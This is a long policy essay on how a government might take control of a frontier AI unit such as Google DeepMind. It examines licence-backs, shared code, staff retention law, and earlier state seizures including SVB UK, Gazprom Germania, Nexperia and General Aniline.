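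The unit's trade secrets, including its methods for choosing training data and its records of failed experiments, are worth more than its patents. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, which the government must pay for if it takes them. After a split, both sides would know many of the same secrets, and either could destroy their value by publishing them.

The usual solution is to assign the technology to the unit and license it back to the parent, as one of the plans for DeepMind's independence would have done. The licence would have to survive a change of owner and specify whether Google could modify the models, offer them to cloud customers and use them to train new ones. It should also be non-exclusive, so that the state could license the same models to others. The clause on improvements would be the hardest. If Google made a DeepMind model faster, DeepMind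 would want the improvement, but Google would not want to give its engineers' work to a government for free.

Assigning the unit's code is more complicated because Google keeps most of its software in one shared repository, which held about two billion lines in 2015. The programs that train Gemini depend on storage, networking and security code that other teams wrote. Google's build tools record which pieces each program needs, so engineers could extract those pieces and give both companies a copy. The unit's copy might contain details of how Search works, or reveal security flaws that Google's systems still had. Some programs also send requests to services that only Google runs, and would fail without them.

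A regulator could find these gaps by making DeepMind rebuild its training software outside Google once a year and use it to train a small model. The first attempt would probably fail, but DeepMind and the regulator would learn from it what was missing.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the best available model for a licence-back. Microsoft (2025) announced the following terms in October 2025. They refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which an independent expert panel would have to confirm once OpenAI declared it.

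| Technology | How long Microsoft's rights last |
|---|---|
| Models and products, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Confidential research methods, and models meant only for research or internal use | Until the panel confirms AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Consumer hardware | No rights |

The earlier cut-off for research does not apply to model designs, weights, or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft therefore has rights to everything it needs to keep OpenAI's released models in service. If a state acquired OpenAI, it would take on these obligations, and Microsoft might have a claim to new models that the state had paid for. To get exclusive control, the state would have to buy back Microsoft's rights or cancel them by law.

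A licence for Google could usefully treat internal models separately, as the October terms do, because a laboratory's most capable model may be one it has not released. Under those terms, Microsoft's rights to unreleased models end by 2030, so OpenAI could apparently keep a later model from Microsoft by using it only internally. A DeepMind licence could exclude unreleased models from the first day, which would fit a rule that kept them on the unit's own machines.

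The agreement also limits the computing used for derived models, which an inspector can measure more easily than the resemblance between two models. The limits apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared it. But the companies set them well above the computing used to train the leading models of 2025, so they restricted Microsoft very little at first.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement again six months later, in April 2026. OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud company, although they normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of technical progress. The April announcement does not mention the expert panel, the research licence or the computing limits, so it is unclear whether they still apply. Microsoft kept its 27 per cent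 stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

Both companies wanted this partnership to work and still had to renegotiate it within six months. Google and a state that had just seized DeepMind would find renegotiation much harder. Their licence would need an arbitrator who could adjust its terms. Fixed dates would be safer than a milestone such as AGI, which the two sides could dispute for years.

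Microsoft now also licenses its own models. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) describes an offer that lets customers adapt one of Microsoft's MAI models and run it in their own Azure accounts, without Microsoft publishing the weights. Because Microsoft supplies both the model and the cloud, it can enforce its terms technically as well as in court. DeepMind could not enforce its terms technically if Google ran the licensed model in Google's own data centres.

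### TikTok's American venture

The United States recently separated part of a large technology group, but the former owner kept key intellectual property. A 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app's American operations or lose access to the American market. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In January 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over much of the American business.

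The joint venture's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* (Silver Lake), names Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX as managing investors, with 15 per cent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit of 20 per cent. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, is one of the venture's seven directors.

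The venture is responsible for American users' data, which it keeps in Oracle's cloud under a security programme that outside experts audit. It also decides what content to remove, reviews the app's source code with Oracle's help, and uses American data to retrain the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos people see.

ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in that algorithm. Trivium China (2026) found the January announcement unclear on this point but cited a December memo in which Chew told staff that ByteDance would license the algorithm to the venture for a fee. Legis1, summarising an analysis by Congress's research service, also says that ByteDance owns the algorithm and the venture holds a licensed copy. Retraining changes what the algorithm has learned about users' tastes but does not by itself replace the code that ByteDance's engineers wrote.

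ByteDance also kept much of the commercial side. TikTok's global business still manages advertising, online shopping and the American app's connection to the rest of the world. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes how some American employees learned by memo that they would work for a ByteDance-owned company instead of the new venture. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would continue to earn ByteDance meaningful revenue, and that the deal resembled a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

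Critics doubt that this satisfies the 2024 law, which forbids any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance after the sale, including cooperation on the algorithm or an agreement to share data. In September 2025 a spokesperson for the House China committee called for a "fully decoupled algorithm", according to *TikTok deal is done; Trump wants praise while users fear MAGA tweaks* (Belanger, 2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, objected in *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) that the app still had ties to China.

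Senator Edward Markey, who had opposed the law, wrote to the venture in May 2026 that the licence was the kind of continuing relationship Congress wanted to end. Markey (2026) also questioned whether the venture could check ByteDance's code. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines, and a Justice Department official had earlier cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. Updates make checking harder, because if ByteDance sent an urgent security fix containing hidden harmful code, the venture would have to either install it unchecked or leave users exposed during the review. Markey asked whether ByteDance had supplied the code once or would keep supplying it, and what data would flow back.

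*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026) was filed in March for two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former TikTok employee. It alleges that ByteDance's deep operational relationship with TikTok still lets it take Americans' data and influence what they see. The investors would benefit if TikTok lost market share. The government planned to ask the court to dismiss the case.

The government's lawyers consider the venture independent. In July, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. It noted that ByteDance is a minority shareholder and cannot overrule the board's security policies, and that ByteDance staff may not directly retrieve data from the protected system. In August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) allowed federal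 agencies to use the app again.

The opinion is weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. Its account of how the venture works comes from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. It does not discuss the licence or whether the deal meets the 2024 law's ban on an operational relationship, a question for the president. A rule against retrieving data "directly" leaves open what data ByteDance's advertising and shopping businesses receive in their ordinary work.

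The venture shows that control of user data can move without ownership of the software that processes it. Its founders had a head start because they built it on TikTok's existing American data-security organisation. A government that wanted to separate DeepMind's data quickly would benefit from similar preparation.

The TikTok deal is a less useful precedent for weights, because the US government wanted to stop ByteDance from influencing the American app, not to take away its algorithm, which ByteDance can still use everywhere else. The deal also resembles DeepMind's situation only in part. DeepMind would own its models, with Google as the customer. But for the shared code underneath them, DeepMind, like the TikTok venture, would run its former parent's software and might have to wait for updates. To avoid that, the law could give DeepMind a complete copy of the code and a permanent right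 to modify it, and require DeepMind's engineers to maintain that copy themselves for several months of each year while Google could still help.

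## Whether the staff would stay with the unit

The law can keep machines, patents and weights inside a ring-fenced unit, but engineers can resign. DeepMind, for example, would have little use for a complete copy of Google's code without engineers who understood it.

Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's researchers, pay some of them partly in Alphabet shares and are party to their confidentiality agreements. If Britain took the only share in DeepMind Technologies, those researchers would still work for Alphabet, so keeping them with the unit would be difficult even if nobody resigned.

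### Who moves when a business changes hands

British law can move employees along with the business they work in. Under *The Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006*, usually called TUPE, an employee's contract continues as if the employee had signed it with the new owner. Pay, other terms and length of service carry over, according to *Transferring employees TUPE*, guidance from Acas, Britain's workplace-advice body.

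The rules have gaps that matter for an AI unit. They apply only if the part of the organisation that moves is in the UK, according to Acas' *What a TUPE transfer is*, so they would not cover the Gemini leaders in California. The 2006 Regulations also exclude temporary assignments, so a Search engineer on loan to DeepMind for six months would stay with Google. And TUPE does not normally apply to a sale of shares, because the employer stays the same, according to *TUPE transfer* by the charity Working Families. But having the same employer does not help keep staff with the unit if the company being sold employs nobody.

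In a 2010 case about catering staff at the brewer Heineken, the EU's highest court ruled that workers can move with the group company they permanently work for even if another company in the group employs them. British courts might read their own regulations more narrowly. A ring-fence could avoid this uncertainty by requiring the unit to employ its own researchers from the start.

Even then, an employee can refuse to work for the new employer. According to the British government's guidance, *Transfers of employment contracts*, this counts as resigning and requires no notice. Someone whose working conditions become significantly worse can also resign and claim unfair dismissal. Pay in shares could cause many such disputes, because a nationalised DeepMind could not issue Alphabet stock, and unvested awards usually lapse when someone leaves the group. The United States has no general equivalent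 of TUPE. If a state took over only the assets of an American laboratory, it would have to offer each researcher a new job.

### Non-competes and compelled work

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a time after leaving. California's state code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, voids these clauses and any other contract that restrains someone from practicing a lawful profession, however narrow the restraint. Since 2024 this has applied wherever the employee signed the contract. According to LexBlog, someone who agreed to a non-compete elsewhere is free of it on taking a job in California.

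British courts enforce non-competes if they protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and last no longer than is reasonable, which is rarely more than a year in practice. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used clauses of six months to a year for some staff in London. But a non-compete protects whichever employer holds the contract. If a researcher in London refused to transfer, the clause would stay with Google, which could ignore it and offer the researcher a new job the same week. If the researcher did transfer, the unit would inherit the clause, although the researcher could probably escape it by moving to California.

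Confidentiality terms are valid in both places. Researchers can take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's secrets, and companies do sue when they believe secrets have been taken. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get secrets from job candidates. The same law could hinder the state after a takeover. DeepMind's remaining staff would know a great deal about Google's systems, and Google could accuse them of misusing that knowledge unless the takeover law allowed them to use it.

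A state generally cannot order researchers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, bans forced labour. A British statute of 1992 also stops courts from ordering an employee to work. The bans on forced labour exempt military service, and the Convention also exempts work required in emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community. Britain sent conscripts to work in coal mines during the Second World War, and an overseer could see whether they had dug any coal. It would be harder to tell whether a reluctant researcher who attended every meeting was contributing anything.

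### What researchers have done when they could leave

In November 2023, OpenAI's board found that legal control gave it little power without the staff's support. It dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a new research laboratory to run, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

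Nobody knows how many would have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, a sale that OpenAI's collapse would have ruined. Still, the threat was credible because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the machines OpenAI used. Google would have both advantages immediately after a state took DeepMind from it.

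Large companies have also hired away a start-up's leaders while paying for a licence to its technology, without buying the start-up itself.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | Turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Stopped training its own large models |
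| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Sold the rest of the business to Cognition, another start-up, within days |

The licences were non-exclusive, so each start-up kept its technology. Character.AI also kept most of its staff, but it gave up the research that had made it valuable.

Google spent $2.7 billion to secure Noam Shazeer, Character.AI's co-founder, but kept him for less than two years. Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and was jointly leading Gemini's development, announced a move to OpenAI on 18 June 2026. Two days later, John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Nolan reported that two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler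 and Alexander Pritzel, followed.

Engineers told Nolan that the departures were due to aggressive offers from competitors, frustration that Gemini was behind on coding, and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubts that money explains Jumper's move and suspects that Anthropic offered better science. Neither researcher had given a public reason. Google lost them even though it was already trying hard to keep top researchers by awarding them stock options that vest faster than usual.

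### Emptying a unit without moving an asset

A parent that expected the state to take over its AI unit could copy these deals. Suppose Google offered 40 of DeepMind's best researchers jobs at another Alphabet company, and each resigned separately to take one. No weights, code or patents would change hands, and Google would not need to buy a licence because its licence-back would already cover the technology. The unit's accounts might improve, since its wage bill would fall. The state would then take over a unit that still had every listed asset but hardly anyone who could build the next model.

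American-style limits on dealings between affiliates would not stop staff from resigning, because a resignation is not a transaction. A British-style ring-fence would work better if it barred the rest of the group from frontier research, since the 40 could not lawfully resume their old work at Google. But they could still work on smaller models there, or Google could pay them to wait until the rules changed.

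Competition law offers a way to close the gap. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to acquiring a business, although it found no harm to competition and cleared the deal. A ring-fencing law could likewise treat a team as an asset and require the parent to get a regulator's consent before hiring more than, say, ten of the unit's researchers in a year.

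### Know-how that nobody can seize

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, makes the most detailed argument that a government takeover would fail because of the staff. It starts by claiming that there is no recipe for a leading model. Researchers choose settings for a training run partly by instinct, get excellent results they cannot explain, and make early bets that determine what the laboratory can attempt a year later. Much of what they know has never been written down, so a state cannot confiscate it. The people who know most are often already rich and can leave whenever they like.

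The essay then describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without some of its refusals. Employees work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Three or four important people leave within a month, and managers spend their time reorganising. Investors and customers lose confidence. The government rescues the company in return for seats on its board, and ends up controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind.

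Real events since then fit this story only partly. The government put Anthropic under severe pressure in 2026, yet Jumper joined the company while its two best models were offline on government orders. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands earlier that year, which may have made it more attractive. Employees of a state-controlled laboratory would have no such refusal to support, and some people at DeepMind say they resigned over a Pentagon contract alone.

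jhallard also cites Meta, which hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on enormous pay and had not caught up by early 2026. By August, though, Meta had a better model than Google's best, according to Artificial Analysis. Several of its expensive recruits had left by then, so money seems to have bought progress without buying much loyalty. xAI had also built a competitive laboratory within two years of its founding. Tacit knowledge evidently spreads when researchers change jobs, and a state could hire some of it back.

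The argument about luck is weaker than the one about judgement. If success depends heavily on luck, particular researchers matter less, and a state with plenty of computing power could make more attempts. Judgement about which attempts to make is harder to replace. A government would need a great deal of it to build a safer successor to an existing model, but less to keep that model running.

### Agents in place of staff

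AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may be making laboratories less dependent on individuals. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

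In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. A unit that lost that share of its researchers but kept its agents might continue for a while. But the survey question was hypothetical. The researchers with the best offers elsewhere would also leave first, and they would probably include those whose judgement the others relied on.

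The agents are also better at some tasks than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. After a takeover, agents could help keep a training run going, but would be much less reliable at rebuilding the software that DeepMind had shared with Google.

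Some unwritten know-how already seems to be passing to the agents. An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell as people took their problems to agents instead, and one team stopped its sessions. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work, and people still decided which ideas to pursue, though this may be changing. The Rundown AI reports that staff credited humans for the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

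jhallard accepts that automation could undermine the whole argument. A laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, whereas one that 15 executives run with the help of agents would resemble a defence contractor, and governments know how to manage those. On this view a patient government should wait. But a parent could also hire 15 people far more easily than 200. With its own chips, a licence to the models and the same agents, Google might need only those 15 to start again.

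### Ways to keep people

The unit could give its researchers shares of its own, which would rise with its success far more than Alphabet's do. This would counter the appeal of joining OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. But if the state bought the shares at a fair price during the takeover, the researchers would have their money and so would have less reason to stay. If it let them keep their shares, they might oppose any safety delay to a profitable model.

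Giving researchers shares in the unit might make it possible to bind them to non-competes when they sell those shares. California bans non-competes, but *California to Invalidate Out of State Non-Compete Agreements* (Burnovski Yeyni and Stein, 2023) mentions an exception for people who sell a business or their stake in one. Courts would probably be suspicious if the holding was tiny or the state had forced the sale.

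Retention pay is simpler. Before any takeover, the group could put money in trust for researchers who are still with the unit one and two years afterwards. At $5 million a year each, keeping 200 people for two years would cost $2 billion, about half a week of Alphabet's recent capital spending. But a competitor could offer to replace any payments a researcher lost by leaving, and the money would reward people more for staying than for working hard. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls it misguided to think that governments can win AI experts just by paying more. Top researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their methods. A state could guarantee the computing power, but a takeover would give officials the final say over what to build.

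Under dual employment, researchers would have contracts with both the unit and the parent, and could keep their Alphabet shares after a takeover. That might suit engineers who maintain shared systems for a few months while the two companies separate. It would be risky for senior researchers, because Google would still influence their pay and promotion while they handled the state's secrets. TUPE might also not transfer them with the unit if a tribunal decided that they did not belong to it.

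The last option is to stop the parent from rehiring people for a year or so. Google could not safely promise this in a private contract, because in 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies end agreements not to approach one another's staff. A legislature would have to impose the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic could still hire the researchers, who might reasonably object to losing job offers because of who used to own their laboratory. The limit would also have to cover start-ups that the parent funds. Otherwise, Alphabet could back researchers who left DeepMind, as it backed Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop.

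## What happened when states took control of one company in a group

No state has yet taken over a frontier AI unit, but governments have taken single companies out of groups in banking, energy, chipmaking and chemicals. In each of the four cases below, the company still depended on something its group had supplied.

| Case | Legal power | Separate beforehand | Still needed from the group | Outcome |
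|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank UK, 2023 | Compulsory share transfer under banking law | Own company, capital and cash | Technology and payment systems | HSBC bought it for £1 |
| Gazprom Germania, 2022 | Foreign-trade law, then energy-security law | Own company, gas storage and customers | Russian gas | State ownership; Germany now plans a sale |
| Nexperia, 2025 | A law on essential goods and, separately, a court's powers over companies | Own company, patents and European factories | Packaging plant in China | The business has split in two |
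| General Aniline and Film, 1942 | Wartime law on enemy property | Own company, factories and patents | German research | Public sale in 1965 |

### Silicon Valley Bank UK

Silicon Valley Bank's British business was a branch, legally part of the American bank, until July 2022. The British regulator had asked the bank to turn it into a subsidiary because it expected the business to outgrow the limit for branches. The change came eight months before the parent failed.

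The Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) describes the subsidiary's last day under its old owner. On Friday 10 March 2023, the subsidiary met every withdrawal, but its deposits fell from £9.6 billion to £6.7 billion and its cash from £2.6 billion to £335 million. It still had separate capital, with assets exceeding debts by £1.4 billion, but it relied on its parent for technology, including the systems that made its payments. The Bank therefore concluded that it could not survive the parent's bankruptcy.

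American regulators closed the parent at about 5 p.m. British time that day. Six hours later the Bank of England announced that it would put the subsidiary into insolvency because it had no buyer. Several bidders then came forward, and by 7 a.m. on Monday the Bank had transferred all the shares to HSBC. The Bank's *Statement on Silicon Valley Bank* explains that the transfer needed no consent from the subsidiary, its shareholders or its customers.

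The sale worked because HSBC could supply cash immediately and the American agency in charge of the failed parent helped keep the shared systems available. Alphabet would not have the agency's reasons to help whoever took control of DeepMind.

Britain's ring-fence obstructed the rescue. The buyer was HSBC's ring-fenced bank, and Silicon Valley Bank UK did business on both sides of the ring-fence. The law already gave rescued banks a partial exemption for four years, but HSBC would not buy without a permanent one. The Treasury granted it, on condition that HSBC did not move existing business into the new subsidiary or let the subsidiary's core deposits exceed the usual threshold. Ministers could change the law quickly because the Banking Act 2009 gave them that power in bank rescues. An AI ring-fence would need a similar power, or its rules might prevent the takeover they were meant to make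 possible.

### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania was a large subsidiary of Gazprom, Russia's state gas company. Linklaters' *The curious case of Gazprom Germania* puts its 2020 revenue at €12.7 billion and lists gas storage and pipelines among its assets. In late March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom passed the subsidiary to obscure new owners, who tried to liquidate it. Nobody had notified the German government of the transfer, although the law required it.

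That breach gave Germany legal grounds to intervene. On 4 April the economics ministry appointed the federal network regulator as trustee over all the voting rights, initially until the end of September (BMWK, 2022). The order, which Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* reproduces, let the regulator appoint and dismiss managers and give them instructions. The company also needed the regulator's approval to dispose of its assets.

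Germany gained control of the company's management in a day, but Russia still controlled the gas. In May Russia imposed sanctions on the company and stopped all deliveries, according to the *FAQ* of SEFE (Securing Energy for Europe), as the company was renamed in June. SEFE had to buy replacement gas at very high prices to honour its contracts. Its subsidiary Wingas supplied about a fifth of the German market, including many municipal utilities, so a default could have bankrupted other companies.

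Trusteeship also left the ownership unclear, so banks and trading partners withdrew. The trustee published a letter of comfort to reassure them (Bundesnetzagentur, *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*), but this wasn't enough. By November the state had raised its loans from €11.8 billion to €13.8 billion, more than the company's revenue in 2020.

The ministry then nationalised SEFE under an energy-security law. According to BMWK (2022), it reduced the company's share capital to zero, which removed the old shareholder, and a state holding company put in €226 million of new capital. The state later turned €6.3 billion of its loans into equity. OSW's *EC conditionally approves state aid to Uniper and SEFE* (2023) reports that Gazprom let the deadline for a legal challenge pass. The EU approved the aid on conditions, including limits on SEFE's acquisitions until the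 end of 2026.

SEFE survived, and the government is now moving towards a sale, according to n-tv's *Bericht* (2026). *Privatisierung ehemaliger Gazprom-Tochter könnte Milliarden bringen* (n-tv, 2026) suggests the sale could bring in billions but raises the question of who is entitled to the money.

A state that took over an AI unit could face similar replacement costs if the parent stopped supplying computing. SEFE could buy the same gas from other suppliers, but a unit that trains on Google's own chips might be unable to buy equivalent computing at any price for months.

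### Nexperia

Of the four cases, Nexperia most closely resembles a hostile takeover of a healthy AI unit. It makes simple chips for cars and electronics, more than 110 billion products a year. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, owned it through Yuching Holding. On paper, the Dutch business was well separated. Nexperia B.V., based in Nijmegen, is the registered owner of the patents and trademarks the group uses worldwide, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

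Nexperia's manufacturing was less separate. The company makes its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. Evertiq's *Nexperia halts wafer supplies to China* (2025) reported that it sent about 70 per cent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, which encloses each chip and adds its connections.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, for the first time since 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. For up to a year, the company would need government approval for strategic decisions such as moving parts of the business or dismissing executives, but the minister did not take it over.

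The Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, went further after some of Nexperia's directors asked it to investigate. In early October it suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and transferred all the shares but one to an administrator. Yuching still owns the shares but has lost the majority of the votes. The one share it kept lets it attend meetings and see shareholder information, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

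China retaliated with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese plants, effective 4 October, according to Caixin Global's *China hits Nexperia with export curbs after Netherlands freezes assets* (2025). The Chinese subsidiaries then stopped following orders from headquarters in Nijmegen. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) accuses them of misappropriating company seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and refusing to pay for wafers. At the end of October the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the plant in Dongguan. China soon announced exemptions for some exports, DW reported, but by then each side of the company lacked something it needed from the other.

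The minister suspended the Dutch order on 19 November as a gesture to Beijing. The court's measures stayed in force because the court had acted independently and under a different law. A government under foreign pressure can withdraw its own order more easily than it can get a court's order lifted, which is a good reason to involve a court in any takeover of an AI unit. However, ministers would then not be the ones giving the orders.

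The two halves have since separated further. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, a manager at Nexperia China said the unit had brought in wafers from Chinese manufacturers and expected its three main product lines to have a complete domestic supply chain by the end of 2026. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

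The parent, Wingtech, has suffered too, with revenue falling by 94 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Much of the fall is probably due to accounting, since a parent normally stops counting the revenue of subsidiaries it no longer controls. Wingtech had also been selling its phone-assembly business.

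The dispute is now before courts in China and the Netherlands. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan, and in August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. In the Netherlands, Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others, and on 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that breaching the order could cost Wingtech up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China and plans to appeal.

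The court-appointed officials may now look for investors. Wingtech says they proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently preparing to sell a majority stake or split the company. They argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company, partly because of other countries' export controls.

### General Aniline and Film

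The United States controlled General Aniline and Film, a maker of dyes, chemicals and photographic film, for 23 years. The German chemical group IG Farben had controlled the company through a Swiss holding company, later known as Interhandel. In January 1942 the Treasury removed five senior executives whom it considered too close to IG Farben. A month later it took more than 90 per cent of the shares under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had strengthened after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

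Taking General Aniline's shares gave the US government control of its factories, workforce and patents, because these were part of the American company. Many of the patents had originated at IG Farben. The research organisation behind them remained in Germany, so the new managers built another, with a central laboratory in Pennsylvania. The film division developed a German colour process into a product for the armed forces. The government separately seized tens of thousands of patents that enemy owners held directly and licensed them widely to American firms for a nominal fee. General Aniline's competitors could therefore use much of the same German chemistry.

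Management was a persistent weakness. The US government chose the directors, and critics regarded some of them as political appointees. Jack Frye, who became president in 1947, had previously run an airline. The dispute over its ownership also made it hard for the company to raise money by issuing shares.

Interhandel sued for the return of its shares in 1948, arguing that it was a neutral Swiss company that had cut its ties to IG Farben in 1940. The law barred the government from selling the shares while the suit continued. The case reached the US Supreme Court, and Switzerland took it to the International Court of Justice, but neither court settled who owned the company. In 1962 Congress changed the law to permit a sale, and the next year the government and Interhandel agreed to divide the proceeds. The government sold its shares in March 1965 for about $329 million, of which Interhandel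 received roughly $120 million.

General Aniline's factories still made useful products after more than two decades under government control. An AI laboratory in the same position would probably lose its place at the frontier within two years.

### What carries over to AI

The authorities gained legal control quickly in all four cases because each unit was already a company, with shares to transfer or voting rights to exercise. Microsoft AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions, so the authorities would have nothing comparable to transfer. The difficulties came later, because the units still needed things the state could not control. In three cases this was because those things were in another country, and Silicon Valley Bank UK avoided the problem only because the authorities abroad cooperated.

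All four units had foreign parents, and in three cases foreign control was part of the reason the state acted. A British takeover of DeepMind would resemble the Nexperia case, because Britain would hold a company and some researchers in London while the data centres and many senior staff would be in America. The American government could reach far more of DeepMind, but it would be acting against an American owner with full constitutional rights. The German law on unreported acquisitions and the American law on enemy property would not help it do so.

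Silicon Valley Bank's collapse also made that transfer look easier than a takeover would be, because the parent could not fight for its subsidiary or start a competing one.

The former owner could not keep a copy of the main asset and continue using it at full value in any of the four cases. Gazprom, for example, could not use its storage sites in Germany after losing them. Nexperia is the closest to an exception, because its Chinese unit kept its know-how and has started to make products that the group used to make elsewhere, but the unit still needed about nine months to find new wafers and begin trial production. If a state took control of Google's AI unit, Google could run its own copies of Gemini the same day.

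### What an American president could do

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had acted unlawfully, because no statute authorised the seizure and his role as commander-in-chief did not extend to taking private factories to settle a labour dispute.

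Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Government lawyers could argue that Congress has been silent about AI laboratories. Google's lawyers could reply that Congress deliberately let the Defense Production Act's seizure power lapse in 1953.

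Some seizure statutes remain. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear weapons programme. If a company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant and run it to make those goods, in return for fair compensation. An older law gives a similar power over factories in wartime or when war is imminent.

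Neither law fits an AI unit well. The government would first have to place a valid military order and wait for Google to refuse. It is unclear whether a model counts as an article or material, and the power covers only producing what the government ordered, not general research. The "plant" would presumably be a data centre, which might also run Search. A ring-fence could help the government here, because the plant would be much easier to define if only DeepMind used the building.

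Communications law lets a president control certain networks in war or under a threat of war, but a laboratory that trains models is hard to describe as a network. The main emergency law for sanctions applies only to property in which there is a foreign interest. A president would almost certainly need a new statute to take control of DeepMind's research organisation as well as its machines.

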